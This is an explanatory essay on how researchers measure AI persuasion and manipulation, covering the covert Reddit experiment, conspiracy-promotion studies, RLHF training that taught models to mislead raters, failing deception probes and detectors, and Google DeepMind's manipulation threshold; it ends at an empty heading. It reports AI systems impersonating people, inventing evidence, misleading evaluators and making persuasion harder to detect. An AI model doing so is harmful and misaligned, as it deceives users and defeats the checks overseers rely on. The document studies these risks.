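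### The experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Posters can award a "delta" to a comment that makes them reconsider. In a summary of the study, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers argue that participants in ordinary experiments may behave unnaturally because they are paid and know they are being observed.

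Software assigned each new post at random to one of three versions of the AI. The first received only the post. The second also received a model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third had extra training on comments that had earned deltas. The AI wrote 16 possible replies, a second model picked the best in a knockout contest, and an account that appeared to be human posted it, usually within half an hour. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments in all.

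The version with personal details earned a delta for 18% of its comments (95% interval 13% to 25%), compared with 17% for the version that saw only the post, 9% for the version with extra training, and 3% for human comments. The personalised version also did better than 98% of the forum's experts, people who commented often and had already earned at least 30 deltas.

The researchers left out 583 of the 1,061 posts because the posters had since deleted them. If none of those posters had awarded the AI a delta, and deletions were equally common in all three groups, the rates would drop to about 8%, 8% and 4%, which is still above 3% but by much less. The experiment also had no control group of posts without an AI comment. Some posters might have awarded a delta to a human who made the same point, so the rates don't measure the AI's persuasive effect. A delta also doesn't show how far someone's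 opinion moved.

Not asking for consent did have some advantages. The participants were writing about their own opinions and weren't trying to please a researcher. The AI could also use false identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* found that it posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

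But the experiment came no closer to testing strong manipulation. Forum members had invited others to challenge their views, so they were at least as willing to listen as paid volunteers. The conversations were public, so anyone could point out a bad argument, and a researcher checked every comment for harmful content before it was posted. The AI had no chance to isolate anyone, and its task was to persuade people to change an opinion, not to hand over their savings.

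The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but many people objected when the forum's moderators revealed it in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the main complaint was that nobody had asked the users for consent. A statement quoted in *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments* says the study also misrepresented the marginalised groups the AI impersonated and damaged public trust in science. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that Reddit's chief legal officer called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and threatened legal action.

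The university initially stood by its approval, although the lead researcher received a warning. It later told reporters that the researchers would not publish the results and that its committee would review such studies more strictly. The study therefore also lost much of its scientific value because of the lack of consent, since outsiders can judge it only from a short summary.

### Testing persuasion in harmless directions

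Researchers can run a more intense test without harming anyone by having the AI argue for something that is good for people. An AI could spend months trying to get smokers to quit, which would be far harder and matter far more than shifting an opinion about rail fares. It could also debunk false beliefs, as in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026).

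Such tests can stand in for harmful ones only if an AI that is good at leading people toward the truth is about as good at leading them away from it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 out of 100 took part. An AI then argued either for or against the theory, and the participant rated it again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

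The table shows how far average belief moved in the direction the AI argued for. In every row except the third, the AI had permission to invent evidence.

| AI | Arguing for the theory (points) | Arguing against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
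| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The experiments had no control group, because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change in people who talked with an AI about something else.

When the AI was free to lie, it was not consistently more persuasive when arguing for the truth. Measuring only debunking would have given a fair idea of how far the same model could move people toward a false belief, but a poor idea of which model was the most dangerous. Of the three newest models in the table, Gemini was the most effective at debunking conspiracy theories and the least effective at promoting them, while Claude was the reverse. Some of this may be chance, since the intervals around these estimates are several points wide.

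People also seemed to like the AI better when it misled them. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 on a seven-point scale among those who heard it argue for the theory, and by 0.37 among those who heard it argue against. The second experiment found a similar but less certain difference. In both, participants rated the misleading AI as less adversarial and its arguments as stronger. This may be partly because it was supporting something they already half believed.

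After each misleading conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI had probably given them false information. A second AI then read the transcript and corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, one participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction.

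These corrections helped make the experiments ethically acceptable, and a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology deemed the experiments exempt. The corrections don't show that false beliefs are easy to undo in ordinary life. They came within minutes, from an AI that had access to exactly what the first one had said, but few victims of deception get that kind of help.

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of false claims it made for the theories fell from 23% to 6%, and its effect fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. It debunked theories about as well as before. Part of the drop in its effect came from the 15% of conversations in which it didn't argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64% of what it had been, apparently because it chose true facts that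 pointed to a false conclusion. Even without such an instruction, GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations where the researchers had told it to, and belief in the theories fell by 14 points.

If researchers had tested GPT-5.2 only on promoting conspiracy theories, they might have thought it was a weak persuader, when it had mostly refused to argue for the theories. A model is unlikely to refuse a harmless task such as debunking, so debunking can be a better measure of its ability. An abuser may be able to get around refusals, for instance by retraining a model to remove its safeguards, as Costello and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

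The two directions also matched less closely than the averages suggest. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when the AI debunked their theory, but only 7% did when it argued for it. In the fourth, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. The posts weren't real because the researchers didn't want to spread conspiracy theories. Debunking cut the share who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points. Arguing for the theory raised that share by only about 9 points with Claude or Grok and 4 with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. So a harmless test would have given a reasonable estimate of how far AI could change people's beliefs, but would have greatly overestimated its ability to get people to spread a false belief.

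### What harmless tests leave out

Researchers can use harmless tests to measure roughly how far an AI can change beliefs in a short conversation, even when the beliefs are false. Harmless tests can also run for months and involve important decisions. But an AI that helps smokers quit has an advantage because many of them already want to, whereas an AI that tries to get someone's savings has to overcome that person's wish to keep them.

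Researchers can study such resistance directly only when the losses are small. In the quiz study, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, people lost a bonus when they accepted a wrong answer, but nobody can tell from that how strongly they would resist if their savings were at risk.

Research ethics also rules out some methods even when the goal is good. An ethics board would not let an AI isolate smokers from their families, even to make them quit. Experiments with harmless goals therefore show little about what an AI could achieve through isolation, or through months of false intimacy with someone who believes it is human.

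Excluding easily manipulated people also matters, because persuasion affects some people much more than others. Costello and colleagues estimated how much higher each participant's belief would end up if the AI argued for the theory instead of against it. The difference was 17.5 points for the quarter of participants who were hardest to persuade and 39.1 for the easiest quarter. All participants had started out unsure and passed several attention checks, so the range in the whole population is probably wider. Someone who can choose victims could have a much larger effect than these averages.

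Abusers also don't have to follow these rules. The American regulations cover research that federal agencies carry out, fund or regulate, and don't count authorised intelligence and defence operations as research. A criminal group could try a hundred approaches on thousands of people and keep whichever brought in the most money. Researchers can study the conversations afterwards if victims or the police share them, but those records have no control group and leave out everyone who never reported what happened.

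## Does it matter that participants cannot recognise manipulation?

People often don't notice when someone is manipulating them, and a more skilled manipulator would presumably be even harder to notice. An experiment can still measure the influence because it compares the average answers of two groups, and participants don't need to know why they answered as they did. Similarly, a drug trial can show that a pill lowers blood pressure in patients who feel no different.

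Recognition matters for other measurements. If researchers ask people whether an AI persuaded them, those who didn't notice will say no. If researchers want to know how the AI persuaded them, participants may be unable to tell a sound argument from a trick. The problem is worst when the participants' judgement is itself the result. For instance, if people mark an AI's answers as right or wrong, those it has misled will mark its wrong answers as right.

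### Influence that nobody notices

Some of the clearest evidence comes from writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without help. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they stopped typing for three quarters of a second. Hidden instructions made it argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Participants' posts and their answers to a later survey leaned toward the assistant's side. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants didn't notice that the assistant was biased or that it was influencing them.

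*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) describes two further experiments with 2,582 people, on issues such as the death penalty. Participants' attitudes again moved toward the AI's position, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that attitudes also moved among people who used none of the suggested text, so copying the AI's words can't be the whole explanation.

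*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests why people miss this kind of influence. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had chosen which ideas they saw, so a writer could honestly report that nobody had changed their mind. The study can't establish cause and effect, but a randomised comparison detects the influence whatever its mechanism.

People's impressions can also exaggerate what a persuader did. After the donation study, the people being persuaded rated their partner on 14 statements about fundraising techniques, and AI scored higher than the canvassers on every one. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these ratings measure perceived rather than actual use of the techniques, and may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

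### Two conversations with the same score

Suppose two versions of an AI argued for a cap on rail fares, and each shifted attitudes by 12 percentage points. The first version quoted real fares and real trials, while the second invented a study in which a cap doubled the number of passengers. The attitude scores don't show which version informed its audience and which deceived it, so someone has to check what each one said.

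Participants appear to be poor at recognising false claims. In the comparison of AI with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated fact-checker that extracted the claims from each message and searched the web to verify them. They also asked the people being persuaded whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between the share of false claims and this rating was 0.05, so the share of false claims accounted for only about 0.25% of the variation in how dishonest the partner seemed.

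Errors by the fact-checker and careless ratings would both weaken the correlation. The usual correction for such noise is

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

where reliability is the share of a measure's variation that isn't noise. If half the variation in both measures were noise, the true correlation would be 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, which is still very weak. A better objection is that persuadees had little reason to look for lies. They earned the same whether or not they believed a false claim, and might have checked more if their own money had depended on it.

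False claims also seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones. They were as strongly associated with the feeling of having learned a lot, and about as strongly with attitude change. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasive effect across the groups, compared with 89% for all claims, true or false.

None of these studies randomly varied accuracy, though. Costello and colleagues did so in their conspiracy experiments. Banning inaccurate arguments weakened GPT-4o's case for a conspiracy theory much more than its case against one, so lying may help most when the truth favours the other side. Participants in those experiments also seemed to trust the AI slightly more when it misled them.

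### When the participant is the judge

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a separate reward model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the chatbot toward answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters can't tell when an answer only looks right, the chatbot may learn to produce such answers.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long stories, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. Before and after RLHF, raters judged whether the models' output was correct, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. They were paid more for correct judgments.

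| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (pp) | Raters' errors, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models got hardly any better at the tasks, so most of the extra approval was mistaken. In the first row, raters accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after it. Each judgment was either right or wrong, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. Judging by their comments, raters made these mistakes because the trained model defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and wrote programs that passed the simple tests raters tended to try but failed harder ones.

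*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on part of this. They examined the code and found that the reward model never received the stories. The model being trained received extracts so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from them, so it could only learn to sound right. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human ratings. In a reply printed in the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen's team argue that shortening texts is common in training, and that real raters can't check long documents either.

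The critique is a good reason not to treat the experiment as a measure of what ordinary training does. But raters did accept more wrong answers from a model that had learned to sound right, even with the story in front of them. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, perhaps 3,800 words, which takes 16 minutes to read at average speed. Raters had three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a similar point about invented references. Raters can't distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that only looks sourced unless someone checks, and the people who collect ratings for training tend to skip that expensive step.

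Wen and colleagues could count the raters' mistakes because they had an answer key, which for the stories came from people who had worked without a time limit. An auditor who relies on an AI's advice about whether a new model is safe has no such key. Researchers could randomly assign auditors to work with or without the AI and find that its advice made auditors more likely to approve the model, but they couldn't tell from that result whether the approvals were mistakes.

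### What warnings and labels change

Participants who know that an AI is trying to persuade them can resist, so awareness may lower the persuasion score even if it doesn't help them recognise manipulation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning that chatbots may have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans then talked with an AI that argued about housing or another political issue, usually against their own view. In the main analysis, warnings reduced the shift in opinion by 48%. Also telling some participants which side the AI would take made no clear difference.

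The size of the reduction depends on the averaging method. Warnings reduced the shift by 2.1 points, and people without a warning moved by 8.4 points on average, which implies a reduction of about a quarter. The averages weight the experiments and topics differently, so "between a quarter and a half" seems a safer summary than "a half".

A warning can also make people resist accurate information. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) chose participants who held views that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was told to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed, next to a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. The warning reduced the change in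 their views by 28%. Of those who saw it, 22% fully reversed their position, compared with 34% of those who did not.

The transcripts help to explain the drop. People who had read about the bias wrote more and argued back more, rather than losing interest or simply dismissing what the AI told them. They also rated the AI as less persuasive, by 0.31 SD, so in this case people's impressions moved in the same direction as the measured effect. But they had become better at resisting arguments without becoming better at judging them, since the arguments they resisted were the ones most economists accept. Orchinik and Rand likewise call for research on making people more discerning rather than more sceptical of everything.

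Warnings didn't work at all with the biased writing assistants. Williams-Ceci's team told participants about the bias before or after they wrote, but the participants' attitudes still shifted. People may find it easier to argue with a chatbot's message than with a suggestion for their own next sentence. Mor Naaman, who worked on both sets of experiments, told AIhub that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

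People may also accept a distortion they know about. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write political paragraphs with and without AI. Among other distortions, the AI made the writers seem more opinionated than they were. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. Readers were more persuaded when the distortion was greater.

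Labels that say only that an AI wrote a message seem to have little effect on how persuasive it is. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0), although almost everyone who saw it believed it. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages and chosen issues on which few people have firm views, so the result may not extend to dishonest messages or more divisive subjects.

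In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images did lower belief in what the image implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 SD in two experiments. This makes sense because an image serves as evidence that something happened and the label undermines that evidence, whereas an argument about college sport is no weaker if an AI wrote it. Labels can also backfire when they cover only some of the material. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* cites earlier work in which labeling some false news as false made people more inclined to believe unlabeled false news.

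Believing that a partner is an AI may even make people easier to persuade. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking with a chatbot and others with a person, but an AI wrote all the replies. Those who thought their partner was a chatbot argued less and changed their views more. They apparently saw little point in arguing, because they didn't think an AI could change its mind.

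Other studies differ on whether people are more receptive to a message when they think it comes from AI. Stanford University (2025) reports research by Tormala and Lu in which people were more open to opposing messages that supposedly came from AI, because they thought AI was less biased and less intent on persuading them. But the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment with 554 people in which an AI reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when participants thought it was human. The effect probably depends on the subject and on what people expect of an AI.

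This uncertainty also affects the explanation for AI's lead over expert humans. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its replies, persuadees rated it 7.5 points more human-like. If people argue more with a partner who seems human, some of the 4.2 pp drop in the AI's effect may have come from this extra resistance rather than from the slower, shorter replies. Researchers could separate the two by telling a random half of the persuadees in each condition that their partner is an AI.

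What participants know is a condition of the test, like the length of the conversation. A low score among people who have read a warning is weak evidence of how much the same AI could persuade people who haven't.

### Checking the transcripts

Participants are poor at judging how an AI persuaded them, so researchers need to examine the conversations separately. The fact-checker in the 2026 studies checks them for false claims. It found that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Google DeepMind's researchers similarly count manipulative tactics in transcripts.

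A conversation can pass a fact-check and still be misleading. Suppose an AI arguing for fare caps points out that rail travel rose by 20% in regions that capped fares, but leaves out that it rose by 25% everywhere else. The claim is true, but it gives no reason to think that the caps increased travel. Checking individual sentences would also have missed the writing assistants' influence if every suggestion had been accurate, because the bias lay in which ideas people saw.

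Counting tactics has a similar weakness. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) had four language models rewrite human-written persuasive passages, then tested how well language models could pick out the persuasive texts. They scored detection by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are persuasive with the share of persuasive texts that are flagged. Scores were about 5% higher than for the human originals when the rewriting models were told to make the persuasion stronger, and about 20% lower when they were told to make it subtler and harder to detect.

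A single sentence of instruction caused that drop, and an AI trained to avoid detection might do much better. But the experiment didn't measure whether the subtler texts still changed readers' minds. Hiding persuasion may weaken it, as it perhaps did in the eight-week trial, where people barely noticed the hidden arguments and changed their views very little.

Detectors can also fail when manipulation arises in a way their makers didn't expect. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. Earlier researchers had used this kind of probe to detect, almost perfectly, a model they had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. The probe did no better than chance on models that had learned to mislead raters without anyone intending it.

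An AI far more skilled than any human might use methods that no fact-checker or list of tactics covers. A randomised comparison would still show a large effect, but the transcripts would look like those of an AI with excellent arguments. To investigate further without having to recognise the method, researchers could show new participants a plain list of the AI's arguments. If the list had much less effect than the conversation, something other than the arguments must have helped, though it might be something harmless, such as answering people's questions.

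Experimenters could also give participants a strong case for the other side, with time to check both cases, and measure how much of the shift in opinion remained. An opinion that rests on invented evidence should be easier to reverse than one that rests on good reasons. But this test works only if somebody can produce a strong reply. If the AI argues better than anyone who might answer it, a false conclusion could survive as easily as a true one.

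## How do AI developers and regulators use the results?

Google DeepMind runs persuasion experiments on new models and uses the results to help decide whether the models need extra safeguards. Other developers disagree about whether persuasion should factor into such decisions. The experiments show that a model can change people's minds. Google also uses them to conclude that a model is not dangerously persuasive, but they provide much weaker evidence for that.

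### Nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, one for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country (the UK, the US or India). About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The others chatted for at least five turns with the model, which the researchers had given a hidden goal. For half of these people, the researchers also told the model to use particular manipulative tactics ("explicit steering"). For the other half, they told it only to pursue the goal without inventing misinformation or deceiving anyone ("non-explicit steering").

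In the policy studies, people discussed real proposals, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements, one of which was more effective but had a higher risk of side effects. Afterwards they could act on their choice by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. They could also commit money by donating part of a £3 bonus, staking an extra £1 on their investment plan or giving up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

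The table shows the share of people with each outcome, calculated from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers people who started against the position they heard argued. "Strengthened view" covers people who started neutral or in favour and moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
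| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: willing to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
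| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: gave up money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. In finance, 327 people changed sides after talking with the manipulative AI and 175 didn't, so the odds were 1.87. Among those who read cards, 153 changed sides and 282 didn't, so the odds were 0.54. The odds ratio is 1.87/0.54, or about 3.4 (95% interval 2.6 to 4.5). It was 2.1 in policy (1.6 to 2.7) and 1.4 in health (1.1 to 1.8). In finance, 65% of people changed sides with the AI and 35% with the cards, so an odds ratio of 3.4 here means that people were less than twice as likely to change sides with the AI.

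The effects on money were smaller. Finance was the only area where the AI clearly increased the share of people who risked any. That increase may partly reflect confidence, because people staked the bonus on their own final plan, and discussing a plan could make them surer of it whether or not they had taken the AI's advice.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that manipulation worked best in finance and worst in health, but much of the difference comes from how well the cards worked. When told to manipulate, the AI strengthened the views of 56% of people in policy, 49% in finance and 59% in health, compared with 47%, 17% and 58% for the cards. Finance therefore has by far the highest odds ratio on this outcome, 4.8, even though the AI strengthened the views of a smaller share of people there than in the other two subjects. The researchers point out that the health cards supposedly came from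 focus groups, which may have impressed people more than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. People also found the AI less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

The cards don't explain everything, because the AI also got more of its opponents to change sides in finance than in the other subjects. But a developer that relied on the odds ratios alone could conclude that a model is dangerous when the set of cards was just weak.

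Results also varied by country, especially between India and the other two. In policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to act and to give money, although fewer of them strengthened their views. These differences suggest that people in some countries more readily change their answers or give away a bonus. But the comparisons pooled all participants, including those who read cards, so they don't show where the AI was most persuasive.

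### Counting manipulative tactics

Experiments on volunteers are slow and expensive, so developers would benefit from a way to predict manipulation from a model's replies alone. Akbulut and colleagues looked for one by having another AI check the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and attempts to make people doubt their own perceptions. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal.

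More than tripling the rate of manipulative replies made little difference to the outcomes. The share of opponents who changed sides was 49% in one group and 46% in the other, the shares who gave money were almost identical, and none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly. In health, however, instructions to manipulate raised the share who changed sides from 41% to 55%. But the other version of the AI was also told not to deceive, so the tactics may not be the only reason for the gap.

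The researchers also compared individual conversations. People were less likely to move toward the AI's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged an opposing group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations. If the AI appeals to guilt when someone is already resisting, the resistance could explain both why the AI used that tactic and why the person wasn't persuaded.

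Errors in the counting may hide a stronger link. The AI judge classified 95% of clear examples correctly, but it agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to be difficult. People also found the task hard. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, experts' agreement was 0.15 with the AI judge and −0.05 with laypeople.

The counts also depend on whether the AI is talking to real or simulated people. When the AI was told to manipulate, 64.5% of its replies to simulated people contained a tactic, about twice the rate with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because real and simulated people talk differently. They conclude that developers need to measure both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how often it succeeds.

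### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) defines a Critical Capability Level (CCL) as a level of ability at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without further safeguards. The company added a CCL for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described the new category as covering models persuasive enough to change users' beliefs. Current models would easily meet that description.

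Under the actual definition, which is much stricter, a model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI.

Google calls the level exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and it expects it may change the definition substantially. The framework also has a lower level for weapons, covering harm that would be significant but not severe, but has no such level for manipulation. If a model reached the manipulation CCL, Google would recommend moderately strict protection against theft. It sees less need for the most costly measures because the harm would build up relatively slowly and society could defend itself.

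Google also sets an alert threshold for each CCL, to give warning if a model might reach the CCL before its next full assessment. Google can base the threshold on expert judgement as well as test scores. When a model reaches the threshold, Google examines how close the model is to the CCL and prepares a response, which usually includes safeguards. If the model is far from the CCL and the risk remains acceptable, Google may adjust the threshold instead.

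Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how this worked for one release. The company recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific. Some chatted with an AI that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative tactics it could use, while others read cards. Both Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the cards on most measures, with no significant difference between the two models. Google judged that the results were not near the alert threshold and that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical capability level (CCL). Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even without instructions to persuade anyone, but Google found no evidence that this made it more effective.

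Google gives no figure for the manipulation threshold in its account of the test, so outsiders can't tell how large an effect would have triggered an alert. In the cybersecurity test, by contrast, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, which put it above the alert threshold for that risk. Google had already commissioned 13 harder challenges because it expected the old ones to become too easy. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of these from start to finish, which gave Google direct evidence of something the model couldn't yet do. The manipulation test had no harder version that could provide similar evidence.

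The nine studies came out in March 2026, after the release. Google DeepMind (2026) says this kind of experiment is the foundation of its tests for manipulation. By October, its assessment had grown from about three pages for Gemini 3 Pro to about 14 in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has separate sections on threat models, ways of drawing out a model's ability to manipulate, and independent testing. The report's chapter on safeguards covers tests of protections against cyberattacks and weapons but has no equivalent section for manipulation. That would fit Google having again judged the model to be below the manipulation CCL, though it is only indirect evidence.

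### From a low score to a missing ability

Under the framework, a model that hasn't reached any of the levels counts as an acceptable risk, because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm. For manipulation, inferring a model's ability from the test requires several assumptions, most of which are doubtful.

Google has to assume that its instructions drew out most of Gemini 3 Pro's persuasive ability. But in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models were more persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence than when just told to be persuasive. Google instead gave its model manipulative tactics, and two of the most common, appeals to fear and guilt, were associated with less success in the nine studies. Nobody has compared the two approaches on Gemini, but Google's "adversarial" version may not have been the most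 persuasive one available.

In the framework, Google acknowledges that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it does when assessing risk, so tests need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does. The exception doesn't cover manipulation, since a fraud ring or political campaign could easily spend more time on instructions that make a model persuasive than a safety team does.

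The cards are also an odd substitute for a world without AI, because a fraudster without AI would use people. A model's advantage over skilled human manipulators might be much smaller than its advantage over cards, or might not exist, so the test may exaggerate the added danger in this respect. But a model that merely matched those people could do a great deal of additional harm by talking to a million victims at once, and a comparison with cards doesn't show how close the model is to matching them.

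Another assumption is that crowd workers in one country can stand in for everyone the model might manipulate. The definition refers to high-stakes contexts, where the target could be a finance minister or a lonely pensioner. An average over volunteers doesn't represent either of them, since the minister might be harder to persuade than the average volunteer and the pensioner easier. The test also measured donations and petitions, as the policy studies did. When Google later studied finance as well, the AI's advantage over cards in getting people to change sides was clearly larger there than on the kind of subject Google had used for its decision about Gemini 3 Pro.

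Chats that needed only five turns reveal little about influence that builds up over months. The stakes were low for ethical reasons, which probably makes the AI look more dangerous than it is, because people give up part of a bonus more readily than their savings. Since the short chats and the low stakes distort the result in opposite directions, Google can't correct for them just by lowering the threshold slightly.

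The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro gives only limited reassurance. The older model had been in public use for months, but it came out before Google had a CCL for manipulation, so it had never passed such a test before release. The sample was also too small to rule out a substantial improvement. Even with 421 people talking to each model, as the report describes, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 10 percentage points in an outcome that around half of people show. For changes of side, which only initial opponents can show, the figure is closer to 14 points. In November 2025, Chen and colleagues found a gap of 6 points between the most and least persuasive frontier models they tested on the minimum wage. An experiment the size of Google's would miss a gap of that size more than half the time.

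After updating a model, Google repeats the full assessment only if the new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. It judges this from factors such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and sometimes also runs lighter versions of the safety tests. But persuasiveness can change substantially even when size doesn't, as the two versions of GPT-4o showed. A similar update to Gemini could make it a third more persuasive without prompting a new experiment on people.

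Google may still have been right that Gemini 3 Pro was below the CCL. The definition requires severe harm, which a model that is very persuasive in conversation might not cause if few people listen to it or its effects soon fade. But that argument is about how people would use the model, and it could hold even for a model that persuaded better than any human. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that with these instructions and volunteers Gemini 3 Pro showed no large improvement over its predecessor.

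When Google can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it says so and adds safeguards as if the model had. It initially did this for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's weapons capabilities, before further analysis convinced it that the model was below the level. Saying the same about manipulation would describe the evidence more accurately. But no existing test could show that a capable chatbot is below the manipulation CCL, so every new model would need the safeguards, and the label would no longer distinguish dangerous models from ordinary ones.

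### Other developers and regulators

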